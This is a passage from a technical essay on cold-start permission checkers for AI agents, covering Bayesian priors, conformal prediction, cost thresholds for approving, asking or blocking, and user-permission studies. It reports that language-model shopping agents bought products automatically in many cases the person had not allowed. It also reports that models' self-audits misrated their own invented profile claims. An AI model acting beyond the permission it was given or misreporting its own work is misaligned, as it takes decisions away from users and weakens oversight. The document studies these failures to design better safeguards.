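A checker becomes overconfident if it underestimates how much people differ. In the refund example, two noisy readings of Ines's value for a refund average $90. The standard deviation of this value across travellers is $30, but suppose the checker has estimated it at $10, perhaps from a small group of similar early users. It then estimates Ines's value at $43 instead of $57, and puts the chance that the nonrefundable ticket suits her at 78% instead of the correct 39%. Across all travellers, its 95% ranges contain the true value only about half of the time.

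A Bayesian method can still produce false confidence. *HB-PVI* (2026) uses a hierarchical Bayesian framework to adapt activity recognition to individuals, and predicts whether each way of adapting will make the results worse. For one way of adapting, the cases with the highest predicted chance of worse results, about 88%, had the lowest observed rate, about 13%. Comparing predicted and observed rates on new data exposed the problem, and the same test would work for a checker, although predicting choices is a different task from recognizing activities.

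### Five choices from one afternoon

In the divided population, travellers agree to share a mobile number 80% of the time on average, but individuals differ sharply. Suppose one traveller accepts five requests in one afternoon, all from hotels on a tour that their employer booked. If the checker counts these as five acceptances, it predicts a 97% chance that the traveller will accept the next request. If it counts the afternoon as one acceptance, it predicts 90%.

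Most episodes fall somewhere in between, because choices on one trip are related without being identical. If a record has $n$ choices in episodes of $m$ choices each, and two choices from the same episode have correlation $\rho$, the record is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent choices. Ten choices from two trips, with a correlation of 0.8, are worth 2.4. One person's short record can't reveal $\rho$, but the checker can estimate it from other users who have made several choices on several trips. A hierarchical model can do this by adding a level for the episode between the person and the single choice. This use of population data makes the checker less confident, which is the opposite of what a prior usually does.

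### Decisions missing from the record

Most of a checker's evidence about a person comes from the cases in which it asked, and those are rarely typical. Suppose a person would accept 95% of ordinary purchases and 40% of unusual ones, and that ten of every hundred proposals are unusual. The checker asks about all ten unusual purchases and ten of the ninety ordinary ones. On average, the person accepts 67.5% of the purchases it asks about, though they would accept 89.5% of all the proposals. Because its rule for asking is known, the checker can correct for this by counting each answer about an ordinary purchase nine times, which gives 89.5%.

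The correction works only if the checker sometimes asks the person in every kind of case. If it never asks when it is confident, no one can tell from the record whether it makes mistakes in those cases. Asking about a small random share of them would fix this, though some of the questions would be unnecessary.

Gaps that the person creates are harder to correct. Suppose someone wants 60% of the actions their agent proposes. They answer 90% of the prompts about actions they want but only half of the prompts about actions they don't want, and dismiss the rest. Acceptances then make up 73% of the recorded decisions. With a hundred decisions on record, the usual 95% range runs from about 64% to 82%, which excludes the true 60%. More data with the same gaps would only narrow the range around the wrong figure. The proof of accuracy for PATH assumes no gaps of this kind.

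### Silence recorded as approval

A checker can also fill its record with acceptances the person never gave. Suppose it approves any action with an estimated chance of acceptance above 70%, and logs each approval as an acceptance unless the person objects. A traveller from the divided population never wants to share their mobile number but doesn't read the agent's summaries. The checker's estimate starts at 80%, so it approves sharing the number. Logging that as an acceptance raises the estimate to 90%, and after ten such entries it is 98%.

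If the traveller then notices and refuses, the estimate falls only to 90%, and it takes five refusals to bring it below 70%. An accurate record would have been empty, and a single refusal would then have lowered the estimate to 40%. Each false entry repeats the checker's prediction, so the record drifts towards the prior whoever the person is, and the checker becomes more confident as the record grows. If the checker logs blocked actions as refusals, the same thing happens in the other direction.

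Silence gives a little information if the person had a chance to object. In the shared-calendar example, where one traveller in ten prefers privacy, suppose that people who mind an entry complain about it 30% of the time. One entry without a complaint then lowers the chance that the traveller prefers privacy from 10% to about 8%, a much smaller drop than a logged acceptance causes.

### What a few correct predictions prove

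A short record supports only weak claims, even if it has none of these faults. Suppose the checker has approved ten actions for Ines, and she confirms that she wanted all of them. If the true error rate of its approvals for her were $e$, the probability of ten independent successes would be $(1-e)^{10}$. This falls to 5% when $e$ is about 26%, so that is the 95% upper bound on the error rate.

| Correct approvals in a row | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
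|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One mistake among the ten would raise the bound to 39%. If the ten approvals came from two trips and the outcomes within each trip always matched, the first row would apply. Researchers use the same kind of bound for language models that judge answers. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) notes that existing methods typically assume independent samples.

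A prior can tighten the bound. For someone from the divided population, ten acceptances in a row imply a 95% chance that their refusal rate is below about 9%. But that figure is only as reliable as the checker's estimate of how the population divides.

### Conformal prediction from one person's record

*Conformal prediction* replaces the single most likely answer with a set of answers, and guarantees how often the set includes the right one, without assuming that the underlying model is any good. The checker first scores each of $n$ past decisions by how badly it fitted the prediction, for example by the probability the checker had given to the opposite answer. It then takes each possible answer to the new proposal, accept or refuse, and keeps it if its score is no worse than the $k$-th smallest past score, where

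$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the short proof. If the past and new decisions are exchangeable (any ordering is equally likely), the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$, so the set misses the right answer with probability at most $\alpha$.

A set that contains both "accept" and "refuse" satisfies the guarantee but is useless. For 95% coverage with two past choices, $k$ is 3, but there is no third score to set the limit, so the checker must keep both answers whatever the proposal is. It needs at least 19 past choices before it can exclude an answer. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) uses a slightly different convention that requires 20. Even with 19 choices, the checker can rule out a refusal only if it would fit the prediction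 worse than all 19 recorded decisions did.

The 95% is also an average over the records a person might have produced. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that an "unlucky" set of calibration cases can give poor coverage. With 19 choices and no tied scores, the actual coverage is below 95% for 38% of possible records and below 85% for 5% of them.

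### Conformal prediction across users

Other people's decisions can supply the missing scores, but the checker shouldn't weight every decision equally, because decisions by one person resemble one another and a user with 200 entries would count a hundred times as much as a user with two. In *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) give each of $K$ earlier users a weight of $1/(K+1)$, split equally among that user's decisions. The remaining $1/(K+1)$ goes to the newcomer, whose unknown scores are treated as infinitely bad. With at least 19 earlier users, the method can exclude an answer at the 95% level before the newcomer has made any choice.

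The guarantee holds if the newcomer is exchangeable with the earlier users, but it is an average over newcomers, so coverage for Ines may be lower than 95%. In the hotel arrival time example, a checker that returns only "accept" for everybody has exactly 90% coverage, because it is always right for nine travellers and always wrong for the tenth.

Bounding the average miss rate does limit how many people can fare that badly. If the average is at most 10%, at most one person in ten can have a miss rate of 100%, and at most one in five can have a miss rate of 50% or more. The hotel example is the worst case the guarantee allows. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) derives limits of this kind from Markov's inequality.

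*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that when cases vary continuously, a method that makes the stronger guarantee of coverage for each particular case, whatever the population is like, must return completely uninformative sets. For data with repeated independent measurements, Lee and colleagues offer a compromise that limits the average of the squared miss rates, which penalizes concentrating the misses on a few people. Its sets become much wider if the underlying model fits poorly.

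Calibrating separately for different groups can also help. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) applied conformal prediction to the performance of 50 AI agents. Ranges meant to cover 80% of outcomes covered 80.4% on average but only 64.6% for volatile agents. Calibrating separately for volatile agents raised their coverage to 80.4%. A checker could also calibrate separately for erratic people, once it had enough of their choices to recognize them.

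Unlike these methods, *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) uses the newcomer's own first choices. A newcomer's five choices can't simply be added to the earlier users' records, because those records are complete and the newcomer has only just started. The method instead picks an earlier user with a longer record at random and treats the newcomer's record as one of that length whose remaining choices haven't been seen yet. Half of the newcomer's choices then adjust the prediction, and the other half help calibrate it.

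A test of the method used the incomes of full-time workers who had immigrated to California since 2000. Each area of the state stood in for a person, and each resident for one of that person's decisions. The method used data from 20 other areas plus the first few residents of a new one to predict the next resident's income, with a target of 90% coverage.

| Residents already seen in the new area | Average width of the range | Coverage |
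|---|---|---|
| 0 | $523,000 | 98.3% |
| 5 | $316,000 | 97.0% |
| 10 | $248,000 | 96.3% |
| 15 | $201,000 | 95.0% |
| 20 | $175,000 | 93.8% |

Five local observations narrowed the range by 40%, whereas ordinary conformal prediction using only the new area's data gave infinite ranges with fewer than 20 observations. But a range of $316,000 for one person's income is still far too wide to be useful. The range is wide partly because the method had data from so few other areas and had to widen it to compensate. A checker with thousands of users would avoid that problem.

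The assumptions are a bigger obstacle for a checker. The guarantee from Mallick and colleagues assumes that the length of a person's record is unrelated to what the person is like, and that each person's choices are independent draws. But cautious people may well use an agent less, and choices come in episodes rather than independently. In the researchers' experiments, moderate departures from the assumption about record length did little damage, but the guarantee no longer applies once that assumption fails.

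### Profiles with invented details

A language model that makes the predictions may present the prior it learned in training as knowledge of the person. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured how often this happens. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users, for instance that the user is a software engineer in Seattle, recently went rock climbing and has a cat called Pixel. The models then did six tasks, such as describing the user's home or choosing a birthday gift for them.

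Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, checked the answers' 143,616 claims about users against the three facts. It accepted claims that restated a fact or followed from one by a single step of common sense. It counted the rest as *over-inference*, whether they came from a stereotype or from nothing. A human labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the model's verdicts and agreed with it on 95%.

The models over-inferred in 41.6% of claims on average, ranging from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B. About three-quarters of these claims were inventions and the rest were stereotypes. The rate was 58% for descriptions of the home and 27% for gifts, the task closest to a purchase, where the model could use a stated hobby. The average probably overstates how often a checker would over-infer, because some tasks practically required invention. For example, three casual remarks don't provide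 enough detail for a convincing letter of recommendation.

The researchers had divided the users equally into those who fit common stereotypes, those who defied them and those who did neither. Over-inference was 44.8% for the stereotypical users, 37.0% for the counter-stereotypical ones and 43.9% for the neutral ones. All 12 models showed the gap between the first two groups. The judge counted unsupported claims as over-inference even when they were true, so the gap doesn't mean that the models were more accurate about unusual people. More likely, a surprising fact, such as a kindergarten teacher's 500-pound deadlift, made the models more careful. If so, they would not be as careful with an unusual person whose first few choices look ordinary.

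Sun and colleagues also had each model audit its own answers. Qwen3-8B had the lowest rate of over-inference in its self-audit, 13.0%, but the highest according to the judge. Kimi K2.5 had the highest self-audit rate, 58.2%, but the judge's rate for it was 43.1%, near the middle. Across the 12 models, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.60, so choosing the model with the lowest self-audit rate would tend to select a worse one. The researchers suggest that some models audit their own answers more strictly than others.

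The negative correlation is uncertain, with a 95% range from −0.90 to +0.06. It also depends heavily on two small models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini, and shrinks to about −0.33 without them. It is safer to conclude that self-reports can't be used to compare models. They were more useful for comparing answers from the same model. When one answer had a lot of over-inference and another had little, the model's own audit ranked them correctly 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model.

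Unsupported claims do more damage if a checker stores them. In a pilot with two users, the models updated a stored profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from about 18 inferred attributes to 125, and the model dropped only 0.4% of them per round. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" for a user who later described visiting a big city for the first time. The models had instructions to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, which encouraged accumulation. Sun and colleagues recommend labelling each stored item as stated, inferred from specific evidence, or generated without any. A checker could label its choice history the same way to separate decisions the person made from those the checker assumed.

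### Asking a language model how sure it is

A checker could also have the model state its confidence, and ask the person when that confidence is low. In an early test, *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave models a description of a real person and had them predict which of two answers that person preferred and rate their certainty from 1 to 100. On conversations from PRISM, GPT-4 was right about 73% of the time overall. It was right about 90% of the time when its certainty was at least 80, but that covered only 120 of 991 cases. On opinion-survey questions, it was right about 80% of the time in the 480 high-certainty cases and about 60% of the time in the other 2,535. GPT-3.5's certainty on the survey questions did not predict its accuracy, which was 57% when certainty was high and 58% when it was low.

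GPT-4 was sometimes highly certain even with little information about the person. When Dong and colleagues gave it only the least informative item from each PRISM description, it was still highly certain in 92 cases and right in 88% of them, probably because nearly everyone prefers the same answer in those pairs. On the survey questions, the same change left it highly certain in only ten cases, so its certainty there did depend on the description.

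*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time, and their overconfidence grew as questions got harder. The questions weren't about personal preferences, but predicting the choices of someone with unusual tastes and a short record is also hard, so a checker may be most overconfident about the people it is most likely to override. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) found that models were less overconfident when they simulated a highly neurotic assessor, so a model that answers as Ines might report a confidence that reflects her temperament instead of the evidence about her.

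A few of a person's own judgments help a model predict that person's other judgments. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave models one to eight earlier judgments by the annotator they were to imitate, sometimes with the annotator's spoken reasons. This raised accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points over the same models with no information about the annotator. The reasons helped most but took more effort to collect. Annotators who often disagreed with the consensus remained harder to predict.

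Predictions about real users can also fail altogether. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 computer scientists about a research assistant that had built profiles of them from papers they chose. The scientists often complained that a profile treated something true of a few papers as true of them in general. Four language models then tried to predict which of the assistant's outputs each person had liked, using six examples and the same context the person had seen. None did significantly better than always predicting "liked", which would be right two-thirds of the time because the test contained two liked outputs for every disliked one.

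## Deciding whether to approve, ask or block

If there is a 90% chance that Ines would accept an action, the checker can reasonably let the agent move a reminder by an hour, but not sell her car. Even when the probability is reliable, the decision also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be for her and how much a question would bother her.

### Thresholds from costs

Let $p$ be the probability that Ines would accept the proposed action. Let $c$ be the cost to her of answering a question, $L$ the cost of a wrong approval, and $M$ the cost of blocking something she wanted. If her answers are always right, the expected costs of the three verdicts are

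$$\text{approve: } (1-p)L \qquad \text{ask: } c \qquad \text{block: } pM$$

Approving costs less than asking when $(1-p)L < c$, and blocking costs less than asking when $pM < c$. The checker should therefore

$$\text{approve if } p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}, \qquad \text{block if } p < \frac{c}{M}$$

and ask in between. If a wrong approval costs five times as much as a question, the checker should approve only above 0.80. If it costs fifty times as much, the threshold is 0.98. (Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses the same two ratios to score a checker for coding agents.) If blocking a wanted action costs as much as ten questions, the checker should block only below 0.10.

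When every mistake is trivial, asking is never worthwhile. In a choice between two free seats, for example, a wrong approval and a wrong block might each be 1.5 times as bad as asking a question. The checker should then approve at probabilities above 0.5 and block below it. In general, when asking is too burdensome or impossible, the dividing line is $L/(L+M)$.

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) derived thresholds of this kind for LookOut, a program that read a user's emails and offered to put appointments in the calendar. LookOut did nothing, asked, or went ahead, depending on how likely it was that the user wanted this. Horvitz points out that how bad each outcome is depends on the situation. An unwanted window is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, so the program should then need more confidence to act. Users could enter how bad each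 outcome was for them or set the two thresholds directly. Setting a threshold implies a judgment about how bad the outcomes are relative to each other. For example, approving above a probability of 0.90 makes sense only if a wrong approval is as bad as ten questions.

Suppose Ines would pay $2 to avoid being asked a question, and blocking the $160 ticket would lose her the $50 it saves. The checker should then block only if her chance of accepting the ticket is below 4%. The threshold for approving depends on whether she could get her money back. The table uses the two earlier estimates of her chance of accepting, 76% if four in five travellers are late risers and 28% if only one in five is.

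| If the purchase is wrong | Average cost | Approve above | Verdict at 76% | Verdict at 28% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she can cancel free for 24 hours and always notices in time | $5 | 60% | approve | ask |
| she can cancel free for 24 hours but notices too late one time in ten | $20.50 | 90% | ask | ask |
| she can't cancel | $160 | 98.8% | ask | ask |

The make-up of the population had a large effect on the estimate, but it changes the verdict only in the top row. If Ines can't cancel, the checker should ask even if it knows she is a late riser with a 92% chance of accepting. The middle row shows how much the usefulness of a cancellation period depends on whether the person reads their notifications.

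### One decision or many

For a single decision, only the average probability matters. Suppose Ines accepts proposals of some kind with a fixed probability $\theta$ that the checker doesn't know. The expected cost of approving one is

$$\mathbb{E}[(1-\theta)L] = (1-\mathbb{E}[\theta])L$$

so the spread of $\theta$ makes no difference. In both the like-minded and the divided population, a newcomer has an 80% chance of agreeing to share a mobile number, and the same costs lead to the same verdict on a single request.

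The spread matters if similar requests will follow, because an answer can improve later verdicts. Suppose a wrong approval is as bad as four questions, so the threshold is 0.75. Approving the first request then has an expected loss of $0.8c$, slightly less than asking. Asking may still be better, because an answer updates the estimate, while an approval that nobody comments on barely changes it.

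In the divided population, the estimate for the next request rises to 0.90 after an acceptance and falls to 0.40 after a refusal. The checker would approve after an acceptance and ask again after a refusal (assuming that wrong blocks also carry a high loss), which lowers the average loss on that request from $0.8c$ to $0.52c$. Asking now adds $0.2c$ compared with approving but saves $0.28c$ on the next request, so it is worthwhile if the request recurs even once. In the like-minded population, one answer moves the estimate only to 0.81 or 0.76. The checker would approve the next request either way, so asking now would save nothing on it.

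*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) states the general principle that a question has no informational value if its answer would not change the agent's beliefs, its permissions or the value of any later action. Choosing the most useful questions is a separate problem.

Doubt about the population prior matters even for one decision, because it should change the average itself. Suppose the prior gives a newcomer a 99% chance of accepting, but there is a 5% chance that they are unlike the people it came from and would accept with probability 60%. The average is then

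$$0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.60 = 0.97$$

That is still enough to approve an action with a threshold of 0.80, but not one with a threshold of 0.98. At 0.80, approving would remain correct until the chance of a mismatch reached 49%, compared with about 2.6% at 0.98.

At cold start, other people's choices may justify approving low-risk actions that the person can undo, but they rarely justify approving high-risk actions that can't be undone. The person's own record is too short to help at first. By the bound used earlier for error rates, it takes 14 correct approvals in a row to show with 95% confidence that a checker is wrong less than 20% of the time for one person, and 149 to show that it is wrong less than 2% of the time. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, LightGCN's most confident predictions were right about 96% of the time, which would meet the 20% limit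 but not the 2% limit.

A large population can supply thousands of cases, but even when the average acceptance rate is 98%, a few people may always refuse, as in the hotel arrival time example. The cost rule minimizes the average cost over all newcomers, even if those few people bear all of it.

### Fixed rules for final actions

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) ranks reversibility as the most important criterion for deciding how far to automate an action, ahead of the severity of the harm, because an error that someone can undo is only a setback. In the formula, reversibility lowers $L$.

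Some designers want the agent to stop before irreversible actions regardless of the probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells the agent to consult a person if its confidence is low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a set budget. The agent must therefore consult someone before an irreversible action even when its confidence is high. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models when an agent should pause for confirmation during a long task. Its model measures losses only in time, but the paper suggests that future work explore mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, regardless of the system's estimated accuracy.

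Requiring the checker to ask amounts to treating $L$ as infinite. That is too strict for a $3 coffee, even though it is as hard to return as many expensive purchases. It is much more reasonable when the stakes are high, because the decision then depends on whether the probability is 0.97 or 0.99. A short record has too little data to distinguish the two, so ignoring the estimate loses little. A sensible checker would always ask before high-stakes actions that can't be undone, and use the thresholds for the rest.

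*Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that a policy tied to specific tools should determine which actions count as high impact, so that the model doesn't have to guess from the wording of a request. Pochampally's *DelegationBench* (2026) provides some evidence for this view. It has 156 short scenarios, including 48 pairs designed to differ in a single feature. In one pair, a user asks an agent to clean up the generated files in a Downloads folder, and the agent proposes either to move a file to the Trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days, or to delete it permanently.

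Ten language models judged whether the agent should act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Making an action irreversible reduced how often they chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the human annotators more often than any other model, but it responded to none of the 12 changes in stakes. These effects are approximate because 13 of the 24 pairs of cases used to test stakes and reversibility also differed in some other way. The human judgments are also a limited reference, because they came from three computer science students who agreed only moderately about when the agent should act.

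All ten models also asked the user less often when they had to complete a task with tools than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The version with tools also left out the proposed action and any mention of permission, so the cause of the drop is unclear. When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit written rules about when to ask, they followed them with 97% to 100% accuracy. This is a good reason to put the thresholds in a checker with fixed rules instead of relying on the agent's sense of when to stop.

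### When people allow an automatic purchase

So far, the cost rule has depended only on acceptance. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, October 2026) measured how far an agent may go with a purchase before it has to ask, which is closer to what a checker needs.

The shopping cases were built around real reviews of clothing and hotels. Each case described a shopper with a recurring concern, such as shoes that are too narrow, and a product the agent might buy. In the base version, the product suited the shopper's taste, the available information resolved the concern, the price was normal, the item was in stock, and the shopper could return it. Other versions changed one or more of these conditions. For example, the reviews might disagree about the fit, or the sale might be final.

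Fifteen people role-played the shopper and chose one of three answers for each case: don't buy, confirm first, or buy automatically. One person labelled all 270 cases and the other 14 labelled 60 each, for 1,110 labels in total.

Even when every condition was favourable, people withheld permission to buy automatically in 37 of the 63 labels. They wanted the agent to confirm with them first in 33 of those, and they rejected the purchase in only four. People mostly had no objection to the product but still wanted to approve the purchase themselves.

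The cost rule can include this. Let $q$ be the probability that the person allows the agent to act alone, and let $D$ be the cost to them of an unauthorized action, even one whose result they like. The checker should approve only if

$$(1-p)L + (1-q)D < c$$

In the favourable cases, $q$ is about 0.41. Even if the checker were certain that the person wanted the product, it should ask whenever an unauthorized purchase would bother them more than about 1.7 times as much as a question would. Tang and colleagues are stricter, treating permission as a limit that no expected benefit can outweigh and that the agent must verify rather than infer from behaviour. On that view, a high estimate of $q$ can never replace the person's consent, though it could help the agent decide what permission to request.

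Shimizu and colleagues also gave the cases to 16 language models acting as shopping agents. The models bought automatically in 39% to 87% of the cases where the annotator had not allowed it. Overall, they bought 89% of products described as a poor match for the shopper's taste. Almost none of the models bought anything priced above the shopper's stated limit, so they did respond to an explicit boundary.

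Some of this overreach came from the prompt, which told the models to complete the purchase and not to contact the user unless truly necessary. When the shopper instead told them to buy only if confident and otherwise ask, no model bought a product when the evidence about it was missing or contradictory. But that instruction also made the models far too hesitant to make purchases that people would have allowed.

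### Learning one person's limits

Two annotators judging the same case agreed 51% of the time. Agreement was highest for final sales, at 71%, because nearly everyone wanted the agent to confirm first. It was 34% for products that didn't suit the shopper's taste well and 35% for suspiciously cheap ones. Population data may therefore be enough for a checker to decide to ask about final sales, but not to predict how a particular person feels about a suspiciously low price.

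Shimizu and colleagues fitted a simple model, or gate, to some of each annotator's labels and tested it on the rest. These personal gates predicted the furthest permitted action with 55% to 93% accuracy (median about 72%). Gates fitted to the other annotators' labels scored 30% to 68%. On the easier question of whether the annotator would allow an automatic purchase, personal gates reached a median accuracy of 79% after 30 to 40 labels, with a range of 61% to 93%.

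A person at cold start would not have thirty labels, because someone who considered one such purchase a week would need thirty weeks to supply them. Another comparison includes a prior learned from the other annotators, with no labels from the person. The last column gives the share of a rule's automatic purchases that the person had allowed.

| Rule | Accuracy | Automatic purchases that the person allowed |
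|---|---|---|
| The person's most common answer every time | 68% | (rarely buys) |
| Population prior, no labels from the person | 71% | 59% |
| Best model and instruction for everyone | 72% | 56% |
| Best model and instruction for each person | 72% | 48% |
| Person's own labels, shrunk towards the prior | 82% | 63% |

The population prior was only 3 points more accurate than repeating the person's most common answer, which for most people meant never buying automatically. Choosing among 80 combinations of language model and instruction did hardly any better, even with a separate choice for each person. The bottom row shows a standard hierarchical model, which clearly improved when it used the person's own labels.

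However, the person had not allowed 37% of the automatic purchases in the bottom row. At that rate, approving is worthwhile only if an unauthorized purchase is less than about 2.7 times as bad as asking a question. Shimizu and colleagues didn't design these gates around that comparison, and a stricter threshold would lead to fewer and probably safer purchases. Still, 82% accuracy is much less reassuring than it sounds for someone deciding whether to let an agent spend money.

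Shimizu and colleagues report that a person's limits don't transfer between fashion and hotels. They could test this on only one person, a member of the research team who had labelled all the cases. A model fitted to that person's answers in one area scored 83% to 91% in that area but only 31% to 32% in the other, about the same as guessing among three answers. Part of the drop may reflect a general difference between the two areas, because the annotators allowed automatic purchases in 50% of hotel cases and 25% of fashion cases. A hierarchical model could learn that difference from other people. But if the rest of the drop also occurs for other people, someone with years of clothing purchases would still be at cold start when they first let an agent book a hotel.

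The study's other limits mostly concern the labels. The annotators were contacts of the researchers, spent no money, and judged purchases for invented versions of other people. Two of the 15 were authors of the paper, but leaving them out barely changed the main result (annotators withheld permission in 25 of the remaining 45 labels for favourable cases). Nobody judged the same case twice, so some of the disagreement between annotators may reflect inconsistency in their individual judgments. Each case also gave the price limit, return policy and product evidence in named fields, whereas a checker on a real shopping site would have to work out this information.

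### An evidence check for everyone

An agent can avoid some bad purchases without any information about the person's limits. Shimizu and colleagues tested a check in which a separate, cheaper language model reads the shopper's known concern and the product information before a purchase goes through, then judges whether the information resolves the concern. If it doesn't, the agent must ask the shopper to confirm. For example, if a shopper needs wide shoes and the product page doesn't mention width, the agent would ask before buying.

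The check stopped every automatic purchase with missing or contradictory evidence, across all 16 models and five levels of instruction. With the most permissive instruction, it asked 181 questions, compared with 657 if the agents had confirmed every purchase. It asked needlessly about only 2% of purchases with sufficient evidence. Using a separate model to read the evidence mattered, because the agents' own readings would have caught only 60% of the badly supported purchases.

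These results probably overstate how well the check works, because the researchers wrote product information that clearly did or didn't resolve the concern, and real pages are vaguer. The check also ignores price, refund terms and personal limits, so it would let an agent buy a well-documented pair of shoes for someone who wants to approve every purchase. But it suits cold start well, because it needs only the person's current concern, not a history of their permissions. A checker can apply it to everyone and then use personal data to decide on the purchases that pass.

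### When the person's answer is wrong

The cost rule assumed that people always answer a question correctly. Yan's study of 113 people casts doubt on this. During the simulated day, the agent proposed 18 actions, seven of them outside the assigned tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass and permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Yan calls these seven *overreach*, meaning only that nobody had requested them.

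Participants used one of three permission systems. Some approved or denied each action themselves. Others had a language model that allowed eight routine actions and referred the other ten to them, including all seven unrequested ones. The remaining 35 set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

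Participants with standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Together they faced 245 unrequested actions, of which 148 went ahead. They had approved 133 of these when the agent asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. When asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for people who decided on every action.

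Selection could explain part of this difference, because anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it. But it can't explain all of it, because even when the actions that the rules blocked are counted, 60% of all unrequested actions went ahead for people with standing rules. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already taken precautions, but the study didn't test this. It also can't show how people behave with their own money and files.

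Approving an unrequested action, such as travel insurance, isn't necessarily a mistake. Even people who decided on every action got outcomes that matched their previously stated preferences only about 75% of the time. They may have changed their minds or answered carelessly one of the two times. Participants felt equally in control under all three systems, so a developer couldn't detect the difference by asking users whether they were satisfied.

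Suppose a person who is asked about an unwanted action approves it by mistake with probability $e$. The expected cost of asking becomes

$$c + (1-p)eL$$

For a high-stakes action with $L = 50c$ and $M = 5c$, if answers are always right, the checker should block when the probability that the person wants the action is below 0.20, approve when it is above 0.98, and ask in between. If people mistakenly approve one unwanted action in ten, the approval threshold barely changes, but the checker should block below 0.60. Careless answers therefore strengthen the case for blocking high-stakes actions that the person may well not want.

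Better questions could reduce these mistakes. *Designing for Doubt* recommends that a request for approval name the specific action and its key details. The form of the question also affects whether the agent can use the answer. When Pochampally replied to agents' questions with a standard "yes", the agents went ahead after 97.5% of simple requests for permission, but after only a third of questions about timing.

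Participants may have chosen "ask" so often partly because the four categories were broad. Before writing their rules, they had judged two examples from each category. Their two answers differed in 66 of the 140 cases, and 53 of those cases led to an "ask" rule. Someone who would pay for an airport ride but not a lounge pass can't express that with one rule about spending. Yan suggests having the system look for patterns in a person's answers and propose narrower rules for them to confirm, such as always allowing messages to a particular recipient. For reversible actions, Yan also suggests a short countdown during which the person can cancel.

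### Defaults without a stated preference

When a newcomer has written no rules and made no choices, the checker still has to reach a verdict on the agent's actions. The provider can choose a default, the checker can follow the population prior, or the agent can ask. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, October 2026) argues that an agent must ask before any kind of action for which the person has stated no preference, and must decline the action if the person isn't available to answer.

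A travel-booking agent built to show the difference had six actions, including buying a nonrefundable ticket, sending passport details to an airline and signing the user up for a newsletter. When the platform's default settings counted as consent, four of the six ran without the user's approval. Under the proposed rule, none could run unless the user had explicitly allowed it.

Current products are often less strict. Kochar and colleagues reviewed the documented privacy controls of 30 AI products and found a stated default for only 40% of the settings and actions. They also note that Claude Code now starts interactive sessions in a mode where a classifier approves actions on the user's behalf.

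Asking by default protects people with unusual preferences, who would otherwise have to discover an unwanted action before they could object to it. It also gives the checker real decisions to learn from. The drawback is the number of questions. That number would fall if people soon replaced the default with rules for future cases, but Yan's participants mostly chose to keep deciding each time. Kochar and colleagues acknowledge the risk of repeating the web's experience with cookie banners.

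Declining when the person is away is harder to justify on cost alone. Suppose the $160 fare will expire while Ines is asleep. A wrong purchase would cost her $160 and a missed one $50, so buying is better on average if her chance of accepting is above 76%. Her estimated chance is almost exactly that in a population with four late risers to every hedger, so giving any weight to her right to decide makes declining the better choice. For a known late riser, with a 92% chance of accepting, the strict default would lose money on average but keep the decision hers.

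A provider could ask fewer questions without treating its own settings as consent. Kochar and colleagues let people sort actions into tiers, for instance by how sensitive the data is or how easy the result is to undo, and let the agent act alone in some of them. When Ines sets up her agent, it could ask whether it may follow most people's choices for actions that cost nothing and that she can cancel within a day. If she agrees, the checker can use the population prior to pick her seat or hold a hotel room. It would still have to ask before buying the nonrefundable ticket or sending her passport details to the airline.

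## Choosing which questions to ask a new person

The answer to one question at setup, such as whether the agent may follow most people's choices for free bookings, can settle many later verdicts. Population data can help a checker find such questions because they show which preferences tend to go together and where people disagree enough to make guessing risky.

### What an answer is worth

The *value of a question* is the expected drop in loss from the verdicts that its answer may change. Let $b$ stand for what the checker believes about the person, and let $\ell(b)$ be the expected loss from its best verdicts on all the actions that lie ahead. For a question $q$ with possible answers $y$,

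$$\text{value}(q) = \ell(b) - \sum_y P(y)\,\ell(b_y)$$

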